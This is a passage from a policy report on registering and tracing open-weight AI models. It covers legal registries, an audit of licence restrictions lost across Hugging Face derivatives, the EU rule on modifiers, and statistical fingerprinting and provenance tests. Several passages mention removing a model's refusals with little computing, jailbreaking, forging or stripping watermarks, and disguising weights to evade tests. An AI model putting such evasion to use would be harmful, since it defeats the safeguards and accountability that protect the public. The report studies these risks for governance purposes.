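The federal government came closest in October 2023, when President Biden ordered developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The reports would cover training plans, who held the weights and how they protected them, and safety test results. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would also cover plans for the next six months. This reporting would have started earlier than McKernon's registry, covering models still in training, including some that were never released. But McKernon and colleagues noted that no existing model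 was large enough to qualify, and President Trump repealed the order in January 2025, so it produced little evidence about how well such reporting works.

States have since passed their own laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, also uses the 10²⁶ threshold and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of these models. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Both laws apply to developers of very large models and place no duties on people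 who only download and run one.

The federal government now has a voluntary framework. An executive order of June 2026 called for developers to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare argues that the government has been running something like a licensing system in practice. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information, so outsiders can't check which models it has covered.

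The schemes' requirements differ considerably, but none apply to a private person who runs a model at home.

| Scheme | Who files | What the file identifies | Who has nothing to file |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU database of high-risk systems | Providers; public authorities that use the systems | The provider, the product and its purpose | Private companies using a system they bought; people using AI for personal purposes |
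| EU notification of models with systemic risk | Developers | The developer and the model | Developers of smaller models; everyone who only runs a model |
| Chinese generative AI filing | Providers of services to the mainland public | The provider and the service, and often the model | Companies, institutes and individuals that offer no public service |
| California's frontier-model law | Developers of very large models | The developer, its safety plans and its incidents | Smaller developers, for most duties; everyone who only runs a model |
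| US federal framework | Developers who volunteer | Not public | Everyone else |

### What a filing is good for

Most obviously, a filing provides a name and an address. Hadfield points out that American courts already depend on such records for companies. Each company registers an agent to accept legal papers, so a person with a claim doesn't have to track down the shareholders. An AI registry gives a regulator or a victim the same starting point, and the EU's identity check makes it harder to register under the name of an invented company.

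A registry is most useful for identifying developers who are otherwise obscure. It adds little for a model like gpt-oss-120b, which is already known to be OpenAI's. Unknown developers are more likely to be small companies that put their own brand on somebody else's model, or anonymous people who publish modified weights. Thresholds of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations select the developers who are already easiest to identify. The EU database and the Chinese filing system are more useful here because they select by use or public access, which includes small companies as well as large ones.

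An emergency contact is useful even when the developer is well known. If investigators find that criminals are using an open-weight model, the developer can tell them what it knows about the model's weaknesses and warn the companies that host it.

Registries can also record how a model behaved when it was new. McKernon and colleagues would have developers submit their own test results, so the record would be only as good as those tests. Hadfield describes a draft Chinese security standard from 2024 that goes further, requiring a model to answer a set share of questions from a standard bank "correctly". That makes models easier to compare. But McKernon and colleagues describe the Chinese registry as designed mainly to manage AI's effect on public opinion, so an investigator may learn little from a pass about a model's skill at cyber-attacks. For an open-weight model, a good record of this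 kind would still be useful years later. If the original reliably refused a certain request and the copy on a seized laptop complies, somebody has probably altered the copy.

Registries are meant to show regulators the market, but they show only part of it. China's registry shows that 988 public services have filed and who runs them, which is more than most governments know. But nobody knows how many services should have filed, so regulators can't calculate a compliance rate.

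A registry makes enforcement simpler for services that are open to the public. In China, an authority that finds an unfiled chatbot can act on the missing filing without first proving that the chatbot caused harm. Hadfield's plan would similarly require foreign developers to register before they could sell in the country. Both approaches depend on there being a service to block or a sale to prevent.

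Incident reports provide the clearest evidence of whether companies file what they should. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of software packages. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks this may be partly because it is unclear which incidents the duty covers. Two incidents at one company are too few to establish a compliance rate. But OpenAI has lawyers, safety staff and a great deal of public attention, so if the record is incomplete for OpenAI, it is probably incomplete for smaller developers too.

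Hadfield and colleagues argued that most developers who comply with a registration rule will mean no harm, so the rule helps to expose the few who evade it, and the police can look at those more closely. This could work for a company that sells access to a large unregistered model. It can't work for home users, because none of the present schemes requires them to register. A radiologist who runs a model locally to keep patient records off the internet and a fraudster who uses one on a gaming computer to write phishing emails are both entitled to stay off the register.

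## What happens to the record when a model is copied and altered?

When a developer registers an open-weight model, the entry describes the version they released. Other people can fine-tune, merge or quantize the model and publish the result. Their version keeps most of the original's abilities because those are in the weights. The record is in separate files, and altering the weights doesn't update those files or attach them to the new model.

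On Hugging Face, a model's documentation consists mainly of a licence and a model card, a text file in which the publisher describes the model and can name the model it came from. Somebody who uploads a derivative starts a new page and has to write or copy both, and many people don't. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) collected the pages of 3.03 million models in September 2026 and found a card on 66.4% of them, even though it counted any card file, however little it contained. It also cites an earlier finding that only 37.8% of the models on Hugging Face declared a licence in machine-readable form.

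Popular models have better records. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026. Nearly all had a model card and 85% had an explicit licence, but only 21.2% referred to an acceptable use policy, which lists what users may not do with the model. About 61% had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which allow almost any use and don't provide for such a list. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but its model cards and licences don't mention it, so exact copies of them omit it too.

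Chae and colleagues also describe a "hidden heritage" problem, in which model cards have no standard place to disclose distillation or feedback from other models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that cards tend to get shorter from parent to child and that the phrase "automatically generated" appears in them more often.

### An audit of two million models

In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly one part of the record disappears. In October 2025 they collected the public details of 2,142,823 model repositories (each a model's page and files) on Hugging Face. To work out which models came from which, they read the tags and cards, where a publisher may name the parent, and the repository names, where an ending such as "GGUF" usually marks a quantized copy. This gave them 1,033,781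 links between a parent and a derivative.

Xu and colleagues then followed restrictions on harmful use, such as a ban on using the model for surveillance or malware, down these links. They used a program to score the text of each licence for such restrictions, and checked it on 200 licences that a person and an AI model had labelled. The program was right 96% of the time when it reported a restriction, and it found 91% of the restrictions in those licences.

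The audit starts from 1,916 restricted models with no known parent and covers the 133,812 models that descend from them within ten steps. Each derivation counts as one step, so a quantized copy of a fine-tuned Llama is two steps from Llama.

The share of descendants whose licence still shows a restriction halves every 1.31 steps:

share still showing a restriction ≈ 2^(−steps ÷ 1.31)

A curve fitted to the data gives a share of about 59% after one step, 35% after two, 20% after three and 7% after five. The true share at any one step will differ a little, but the fit is close (R² = 0.98). Descendants of Llama, Mistral and Qwen all lost restrictions in roughly the same way.

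A licence restriction can still bind people after it stops appearing on a model's page. Gemma's licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. A publisher who leaves it out may be breaking the licence, but someone who downloads a later derivative can't tell that from its page. Among original models, the trend is partly towards more restrictions, which gives later publishers more terms to drop. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that licences without use restrictions were losing their share of downloads, mainly to licences with acceptable use policies.

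### How many records can an auditor still use?

A derivative may show no restriction because it has a permissive licence, in which case the record is clear, or because it has no licence at all. Xu and colleagues therefore also sorted the descendants by whether public evidence establishes which terms apply.

| Class | What an auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Decidable | A recognisable licence, and no gap or conflict among the model's ancestors that puts it in doubt |
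| Inconsistent | A permissive licence on a model whose ancestor had an OpenRAIL licence, a type whose restrictions derivatives must keep |
| Undecidable, evidence missing | No licence that the study could class as restrictive or permissive |
| Undecidable, evidence ambiguous | A licence, but an ancestor without one; or a merge of restricted and permissive parents, with too little evidence to say which terms apply |

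Decidable and inconsistent records both count as auditable, since an auditor can at least tell from an inconsistent record that something is wrong. The share of records that are auditable is 0.38 after one step. It rises above 0.5 at some points between the second and fourth steps, then falls to 0.26 after six steps and 0.09 after seven. Xu and colleagues define the "governance horizon" as the first step at which this share is 0.2 or lower, and put it at seven.

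The auditable share and the half-life measure different things. If somebody relabels a restricted model with an MIT licence, the restriction is lost, but the model may still count as auditable. If somebody copies the restriction but merges the model with another that has no licence, the restriction survives, but the model counts as undecidable. The half-life also counts a model once for each restricted source it descends from, while the auditable share counts every model once.

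For most users, the figure of 0.38 matters more than the horizon. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that only 7% of downloads went to models two or more derivations from an original. So people who use a derivative are usually one step from the original, where an outsider can't determine the terms of 62% of the models. The horizon depends on the chosen limit. It is seven steps at a limit of 0.1 or 0.2, but one step at 0.4.

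Some of the study's definitions lower the auditable share and others raise it. A licence that forbids only commercial use is neither permissive nor restrictive under these definitions, so it seems to count as missing evidence, which would make the records look worse than they are. But only OpenRAIL licences can make a record inconsistent, so a Gemma derivative labelled MIT could count as decidable even though Gemma's licence requires derivatives to carry its terms.

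### Merges and Python packages

Licence terms can easily be lost when models are merged, because the parents' terms may conflict. Xu and colleagues found 3,304 merges with at least one restricted parent. Publishers gave the merged model a permissive licence in 6.6% of cases where another parent was unrestricted, compared with 4.5% where all the parents were restricted. The gap remained at two to three percentage points after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the number of parents, though they couldn't fully adjust for the models' age.

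The effect is small, and merging probably explains little of the overall loss. But the study counted merged models with no licence as not having become permissive, so these percentages leave out publishers who dealt with a licence conflict by listing no licence.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether software licences weaken in the same way when programmers build on one another's code. They used the Python Package Index, a public library of code in which each package lists the other packages it needs. Installation software reads that list, so a mistake in it soon causes problems. The researchers started from packages under strict licences such as the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes derived software to keep the same terms. They then scored the packages that depended on them from 1 (as strict as the GPL) to 0 (permissive). The average score fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after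 two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 up to the fifth.

Xu and colleagues conclude that open-weight models lose their records because of how people derive them, and that openness alone isn't the cause. That is plausible, since a quantized model still works when its page names no parent, while a Python package with a missing dependency may not run. But the comparison with Python is weaker evidence than they suggest. Python packages lose about as much of the record at the first step of derivation as models do. The study also left out Python packages whose licence it could not identify, and missing licences are a large part of the problem on Hugging Face. Software developers may also keep the GPL's terms partly because they expect someone to enforce them. If so, copying Python's machine-readable lists would not be enough.

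### Would a rule on the hub repair the record?

Xu and colleagues simulated three rules that a hub like Hugging Face could apply to models with missing licence evidence. Under the first, a model inherits the strictest terms found among its ancestors. Under the second, it inherits terms only if its ancestors agree. Under the third, mandatory declaration, a model inherits terms where it can and the hub otherwise treats it as restricted, so every model ends up with a definite status. The table gives the average governance horizon over 500 runs. It omits the second rule, which performed almost exactly like the first.

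| Share of missing records that the hub deals with | Horizon if models inherit the strictest terms | Horizon with mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 steps | 7 steps |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 100% | Over 30 | Over 30 |

At 75%, results vary widely around the averages. Under the first rule, the horizon could be anywhere from 7 steps to more than 30, depending on which records the hub happened to fix.

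Inheritance does little at first because some lines of descent, which Xu and colleagues call "orphan" lines, contain no declaration. Suppose a hobbyist merges a restricted model with a second model that, like all its ancestors, never had a licence. The second model has no licence to inherit, so its record stays blank and the merged model's status is ambiguous. Mandatory declaration works better because it gives orphan lines a status too.

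That status is a guess, though. An orphan's developer may have been happy for people to use it for anything, and the rule would still mark it as restricted. With the rule, an auditor could reach a decision about many more models, but some of those decisions would be wrong. The simulation also leaves out publishers who lie. For lineages of more than a few steps, Xu and colleagues prefer records that don't depend on each new publisher, such as signed statements of origin, licence terms embedded in the weights, or a list of derivations kept by the hub. They describe these methods as technically immature.

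### What the audit could not see

The audit covers one public hub in one month. It doesn't include models kept on private disks or shared elsewhere. Their records are probably worse, since a person who alters a model for private use has little reason to write a card.

The audit also relies on publishers to disclose where a model came from. If Cursor had put Composer 2 on Hugging Face without mentioning Kimi, the audit would have treated it as an original. Xu and colleagues tested their method for finding parents against GPT-5's judgements and found close agreement, but GPT-5 was reading the same public pages, so it could not have detected a concealed parent either. The method also wrongly assigned a parent in about three in ten of the cases where GPT-5 found none.

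Xu and colleagues used only public pages to place 133,812 models in a family tree, including a great many whose licence terms they could not determine. So when publishers are honest, information about a model's ancestry seems to survive better than its licence restrictions do. This helps with tracing, because an investigator usually cares more about ancestry than licence terms. If publishers are dishonest, the investigator has to test the model's weights or outputs.

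In practice, publishers provided all the information in the audit voluntarily. A registry with legal force might do better, because the original entry would stay on file regardless of what later publishers wrote on their own pages. To cover derivatives as well, the law would have to specify which people who alter a model must file.

### When does European law see a new provider?

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, but it doesn't specify when somebody who modifies such a model becomes the provider of the new version. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published that July, try to settle this. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, the European Commission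 uses computing power:

computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used to train the original model

Fine-tuning normally leaves the number of weights about the same, so the rule depends on how much text the modifier uses. For the earlier example of a model with 14 billion weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens, a modifier would have to train it on roughly another 6.7 trillion tokens to cross the line. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens, or several hundred novels, would use about one 67,000th of that. Averaging two models or quantizing one in the ordinary way involves no training, so neither would come close to the line.

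Modifiers who don't know and can't estimate how much computing went into the original model use a fixed figure instead. The figure is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't.

The Commission meant to exclude most derivatives. The guidelines say that few modifications may currently meet the test, and the Commission's *General FAQ* says that the high threshold lets the "vast majority" of developers build on existing models without excessive regulation. An earlier draft set a much stricter threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ operations for every model, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The 14-billion-weight model would reach that after some 36 billion tokens. The final guidelines explain that the threshold is relative because the same additional text takes more computing on a larger model, so a fixed limit would be stricter for people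 who modify larger models.

Composer 2 is one of the few derivatives that would probably exceed the threshold. Cursor says the base accounts for about a quarter of the computing used to train the model, so Cursor's own training used about three times as much as the base's, or about nine times the threshold. If Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model and Cursor offers it in the EU, the company would have to document its changes and the new training data for regulators and for businesses that build on the model. Like the registration thresholds, the rule mostly applies to companies that are easy to find anyway.

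Even above the threshold, the modifier's duties cover only the modification. If the modifier releases the new weights under a free and open-source licence, the usual exemption removes most of these duties, but the modifier must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the added training data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the exemption doesn't apply. The modifier must then notify the Commission, and the derivative gets its own entry in the official record.

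### Below the line

For everyone else, it isn't clear who has to keep the record up to date. In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), Orrick, another law firm, interprets the guidelines as implying that the original provider normally stays responsible, though this may change if the modifier markets the model under its own name. But the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider about their changes. Alibaba, for example, can't document a fine-tuned version of Qwen that it doesn't know about. Orrick warns that nobody may update the documents.

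Orrick suggests that developers use contracts to require modifiers to submit reports and accept audits by the developer. This could work when two companies negotiate a licence, but people who download weights from a public page don't negotiate one. Such terms could also disqualify the developer from its open-source exemption, which depends on people being free to modify the model.

The guidelines also don't address whether several small modifications by the same person are counted together. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total in case they are. If several people each make a small change to the previous person's version, presumably none of them becomes a provider, even if the final model is very different from the original.

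Measuring computing power can also miss important changes that use little of it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg to sort modifications by kind. Small adjustments and new instructions would be insubstantial, while extensive fine-tuning, training on human or AI feedback, and jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards) would be substantial. This seems a better guide to risk, because someone can remove a model's refusals with very little computing. The guidelines leave some room for this view, since they treat computing only as an indication of whether the model has changed significantly. The Commission's FAQ leaves less room, because it says that modifiers become providers "specifically" when they pass the one-third mark. However, sorting by kind would be harder to apply and would give legal duties to many people whom nobody could find.

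The one-third rule still appears to stand. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists the changes that the EU made to the Act in July 2026, and none concerns modified models. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. The Commission also says it may change its approach as people use more computing for modifications. One of the fixed figures depends on the Act's 10²⁵ threshold. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments wanted that threshold updated. In April 2026 the Commission had not committed to updating it.

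Publishers on Hugging Face rarely mention the AI Act. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than 4 million cards, a million discussions and 73 million notes on file changes, dating up to a month after the Commission gained the power to fine providers. They found just over 1,500 that referred to the Act. This doesn't measure compliance, because a publisher can comply without naming the law. Publishers who mentioned the Act in their cards mostly said who was responsible and seldom how they had complied. Some said the Act did not apply because their model was not a general-purpose one.

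The Act's duties on model providers begin when somebody supplies a model in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. They don't apply to a person who alters a model at home so that it stops refusing requests and keeps the result private. That version will have no model card or filing, so the only evidence of where it came from will be the model itself.

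## Can a model be identified from its weights or outputs?

An investigator who finds a model with no documentation can compare it with models of known origin. How well this works depends mainly on what the investigator can access. Police who seize a laptop containing the model have its weights. A regulator looking into a company's chatbot can usually only send it questions, and someone who receives a threatening letter written by a model has only the text.

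### With the file

The simplest check is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a standard formula computes from every bit of a file. Identical files have the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files share one if the formula is modern. If a registry stored the hashes of every released model, police could confirm within minutes that a laptop holds an unmodified copy of gpt-oss-120b. But changing even one weight changes the hash. Most of the files that SentinelLABS saw on exposed machines were in 4-bit formats, so their hashes would not match that of a 16-bit original.

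To recognise an altered copy, an investigator has to compare the weights themselves. Training starts from random weights, and ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so a derivative still carries traces of its ancestor's random start. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test based on these traces. The null hypothesis, which the test assumes unless the evidence contradicts it, is that the two models started from independent random weights.

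The test relies on the fact that the units in each layer of a network have no natural order. Shuffling them, along with their connections, leaves the output unchanged. If two developers started separately, unit 1 in one model has no special relation to unit 1 in the other. In a fine-tuned copy it is still recognisably the same unit. Zhu and colleagues take a layer from each model, pair up the most similar units, and measure how well the pairing preserves the order:

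r = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (h × (h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units in the layer, and d is the difference between the positions of two paired units. For unrelated models the pairing is a random shuffle and r is close to 0. If every unit pairs with its counterpart, r is 1. The researchers convert r into a p-value, which is the probability that unrelated models would give a correlation at least this high, and combine the p-values from all the layers. An investigator can therefore set the false-positive rate in advance. For example, one who accepts only p-values below 0.001 will wrongly link about one in every thousand independent pairs.

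Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 7B. It identified all 69 related pairs, with negligible p-values. One of the derivatives, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2. That share exceeds the one-third threshold in the European guidelines, so a model can change enough to count legally as new and still be easy to trace. The test also confirmed that Miqu, a 70-billion-weight model that leaked from Mistral in 2024, came from Llama 2.

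Two models can behave alike without being related. When the researchers trained two models on the same data with the same method, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data, the test correctly found no link between them. A second version of the test works on models with different architectures. It showed which layers Meta had pruned in Llama 3.1 8B to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

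Quantized and merged models can also be identified. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a free tool that reads only 100 to 300 MB of a 15 GB model. It always samples the same positions, so it can compare two models of the same shape weight by weight. On a scale where 1 means the samples point in exactly the same direction, a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model.

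A merged model's weights are roughly a weighted average of its parents' weights, so the sampled numbers are too:

merged sample ≈ a₁ × (sample from parent 1) + a₂ × (sample from parent 2) + …, where a₁ + a₂ + … = 1

Solving for the shares a₁, a₂ and so on recovers the recipe. For one merge with a published recipe, the tool's estimates were within 0.011 of the true shares. The tool can mistake other models for merges, because adding a second parent to the equation always improves the fit a little. It therefore reports a merge only when the improvement is larger than is usual for models that aren't merges.

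Bin Adil and Aamir also tested the tool on 15 models from Hugging Face whose publishers had documented their parentage. It identified the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one to find, and made no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. These results are encouraging, but the sample is small. A tool that wrongly linked 1% of unrelated pairs would still have about a one-in-three chance of making no false matches among 107.

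Comparing weights can't detect distillation, which passes on no weights. Zhu and colleagues' null hypothesis counts a distilled model as independent of its teacher.

### A disputed match

Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake such a tool can make, partly because of a dispute in July 2025. An anonymous group compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by measuring how widely certain weights were spread in each layer, and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models. Huawei denied deriving Pangu from Qwen. The analysis then disappeared from the web, and no neutral party could rerun it.

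The correlation of 0.927 is suspicious because unrelated models typically have correlations of about 0.3 to 0.7 on this measure, but people argued about the figure for days before anyone compared it with that range. A registry could give a neutral body the reference data for such comparisons. Bin Adil and Aamir's fingerprint of a model takes up about 1.5 MB, and their database of 37 well-known base models is a 57 MB download. A regulator could store such a fingerprint with each registry entry without having to hold the weights.

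### Marks in the weights

A developer can also prepare for disputes by marking a model before release, for example by embedding a watermark, a pattern in the weights that someone with the right key can check for. Researchers define "watermark" and "fingerprint" in different ways. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "watermark" only for marks that somebody adds deliberately and "fingerprint" for features a model has anyway. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, treats watermarks in models as one kind of fingerprint.

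A deliberate mark is stronger evidence than a resemblance, since an independent developer would have no reason to produce the same pattern. But the original developer has to add the mark, so it can't help identify the many unmarked models that people have already downloaded.

### By asking questions

Companies that host a model rarely hand over its weights, so outsiders need evidence that appears in its replies. Some developers plant this evidence by training or editing the model to answer a secret prompt in a way that no other model would. Most studies call this deliberate mark a fingerprint too. *FPEdit* (2025) tested one method on several models and found that the planted answer survived 8-bit and 4-bit quantization almost perfectly. When a marked Llama 2 model was merged with an unmarked one, the answer appeared 99 to 100% of the time if the marked model made up at least 80% of the mix,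 but only 58% of the time at 70%. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most planted answers also survived fine-tuning on general instructions and on medical conversations.

A developer who reveals the secret prompt to prove one case may not be able to rely on it in the next. Provenance tests on ordinary outputs avoid this problem because they need no secret. In Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, the statistic is simple:

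similarity = prompts on which both models give the same next token ÷ all prompts

No fixed level of similarity proves derivation, so the researchers also compare the suspect with control models that are not its ancestors. For each control, they test whether the suspect is more similar to its supposed parent than to that control. They report a match only if the difference is statistically significant for every control, with thresholds adjusted to keep the chance of any false positive across the tests at or below 5%.

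Nikolić and colleagues tested this on more than 600 models, none larger than about 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95% of the reported matches were correct, and the tester found 80 to 90% of the real ones. Using more prompts found more of the real matches but made the reported ones less reliable. This is because the test checks for resemblance rather than ancestry. With enough prompts, it picks up slight similarities between models whose developers happened to use similar data, so two medical models from different companies might look related. The results also depend heavily on the choice of controls. With only four controls drawn at random from a varied collection, fewer than 10% of the reported matches were correct.

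Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, look for shared mistakes instead, much as scholars work out which manuscript a scribe copied from. Good models tend to agree on right answers, so those reveal little about ancestry. The researchers start with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and keep 40 that the source model gets wrong consistently and confidently, and that an unrelated model usually doesn't get wrong in the same way. They then put each question to the suspect four times, with the options in a different order each time:

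score = replies that repeat the source's mistake ÷ 160

In one example, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B made the same choice as the base model on 39 of 40 selected questions. Qwen3-1.7B, which Alibaba developed separately, did so on 10.

Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma, which doesn't produce a p-value, by comparing its scores for 98 related pairs of models with its scores for 672 unrelated pairs. At a threshold that classified 1% of the unrelated pairs as related, it identified 87.8% of the related ones. That figure combines fine-tuned, adapter-based, merged, quantized and distilled models, so the rate for any one kind could be higher or lower.

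Earlier methods did much worse on the same models. Nikolić and colleagues' test caught 19.4% of the related pairs, and so did the method from *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which had its own test bed of 149 model variants. Much of the gap came from formatting. Chat models normally receive each question with extra text around it, but base models don't. When the researchers left out this text for all models, the best earlier method caught 81.6% and Stemma 89.8%. An accuracy figure from one benchmark may therefore not hold when an investigator tests a real chatbot.

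Zhang and colleagues' benchmark counts a "distilled" model as a relative of the model whose weights it started from, not of the teacher model whose text it learned from. If the same test worked perfectly on DeepSeek's small R1 models, it would link them to Llama and Qwen but would not reveal DeepSeek's contribution.

### Using the order of training

If the developer has kept records of the training run, an investigator can use a more rigorous test that also requires only questioning the model. Models memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) measure the probability the suspect model assigns to passages from the original training data, then check whether it correlates with the order in which the passages appeared in training.

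The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the developer's training run. Developers normally shuffle their data at random, so there is no reason for an independent model to assign the later passages higher probability, even if its own developer used exactly the same data. Similar data alone therefore can't cause a match, an advantage this test shares with Zhu and colleagues' comparison of weights.

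The correlation is usually only between 0.001 and 0.1, but it becomes clear when measured over enough passages. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of models with public training data. The p-value was about 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six. Fine-tuning had also made the three Pythia versions with the weakest results much worse at predicting ordinary text.

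The documentation for one Pythia model states that its developers trained it on a version of the data without duplicates, but the test strongly suggests that they used the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). A registry that relied on the developers' description would have repeated the error.

Most developers of open-weight models keep their training data private, so only they can run the test, and everyone else has to trust the result. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose only part of the order of its training data, such as the sequence of Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders could check the result.

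### From one output

Identifying a model from a single text or picture is much harder. The usual proposal is a watermark, a hidden pattern in the choice of words or pixels that a detector can recognise. Watermarks can work well on a hosted service, but they are weak evidence of which model someone used at home, because people who run the weights themselves can leave them out. Kuditipudi and colleagues note that fine-tuning often destroys a watermark that the base model had learned to produce.

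*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that people can remove, forge or degrade watermarks with relatively simple processing. A watermark found in a text may therefore be a forgery. Text without one could have come from an unmarked model, an altered copy of a marked model, or a human.

Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried their training-order method on text alone, without access to the model that wrote it. The first version looks for phrases that overlap with the training data and checks whether they come disproportionately from late in training. Even for an unaltered model, 640,000 tokens were too few (median p = 0.30), but 1.28 million gave a fairly low p-value (0.025). An investigator would need about 3,200 threatening letters of 400 tokens each to collect that much text. The researchers think the method could still help a developer estimate how much of the text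 on a social media platform comes from its model.

The second version needs far less text but much more computing. The developer repeats the last part of the training run several times with the data in a new order, then checks whether the text is unusually likely under the original model. In tests with a 7-billion-weight OLMo model and two alternative versions, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of about 0.001, but a quarter of the p-values were 0.06 or higher. In experiments with very small models, the test stopped working well after fine-tuning on about 1% as much data as the original training used. The test might occasionally help with a long document and one strongly suspected model, but it isn't a practical way to find out which of thousands of models wrote a letter.

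### Why a match is not proof

Even a very accurate test produces many false matches if an investigator runs it on enough models. Suppose a regulator wants to find every derivative of a dangerous model on Hugging Face, where Xu and colleagues counted about 2.1 million models in October 2025. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the number of innocent models that match is:

2,100,000 × 0.001 = 2,100

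How much that matters depends on the number of real derivatives. The table assumes 1,000 real derivatives and a test that finds 90% of them.

| False-positive rate | Real derivatives found | False matches | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | About 21,000 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 900 | About 2,100 | 30% |
| 0.01% | 900 | About 210 | 81% |
| 1 in 100 million | 900 | 0.02 | Almost 100% |

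At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the regulator would narrow 2.1 million models to about 3,000, which is very useful, but seven in ten of those would be unrelated to the dangerous model. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark is too small to show whether Stemma reaches that rate, because a single error among its 672 unrelated pairs would be a rate of 0.15%.

Running a second test on the 3,000 would remove some of the false matches, but probably fewer than the error rates imply. Models that resemble each other in one way, for example because their developers used similar data, are likely to resemble each other in other ways too.

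The tests with exact p-values can reach the bottom row of the table if their assumptions hold. But even a correct match may not show exactly how two models are related, because one may have come from the other or both may have come from a third. Bin Adil and Aamir mention fine-tuned models that match two versions of Mistral 7B equally well, and their tool reports such cases as ties.

The problem mostly disappears when other evidence has already narrowed the search. The identifier in Cursor's traffic pointed to one candidate for the origin of Composer 2, so a match between those two models would have been very strong evidence. Nikolić and colleagues found that nearly all of their matches were correct when they tested one named parent at a time. Zhang and colleagues advise against using a score as the only basis for attribution or enforcement, and recommend considering it alongside development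 records and licences.

### When someone hides the origin

Most of these results come from models whose makers were not trying to hide anything. Nikolić and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both assume that nobody has adapted the suspect model to evade their tests. Zhu and colleagues' exact test fails if someone has deliberately disguised the weights. Their second version still worked after they replaced and retrained parts of a model, but its p-values have no mathematical guarantee. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that attackers have defeated fingerprints that researchers had believed were robust. They respond by combining several kinds of evidence, so that hiding all of them takes more work and hiding only some leaves a suspicious pattern.

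A failure to match is much weaker evidence than a match, because the model may be independent, disguised, or derived from a parent that is not in the reference database. Registries could reduce the gaps in the database, at least for the models they cover.

### The operator is still unknown

An investigator with access to a model can often use these tests to trace it to its origin, even if every model card along the way is missing or false. The tests can't identify the operator, because every other copy of the same weights would match equally well. They also can't be used if nobody has found the machine, since there is then no file to compare or model to query.

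A developer could try to get around this by giving each person who downloads a model a copy with its own hidden mark. The mark would link a leaked copy to the account that first downloaded it, but not necessarily to the person now running it, since people pass copies on. The developer would also have to keep a record of everyone who obtained the model. Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad tracking could enable surveillance of legitimate research and ordinary users. For example, a lawyer who runs a model locally to protect clients' confidences would be in that record along with any criminals. Storing reference fingerprints of the models carries much less of this risk because it doesn't require a record of the people who run them.

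## Can control of computing power make up for what registries miss?

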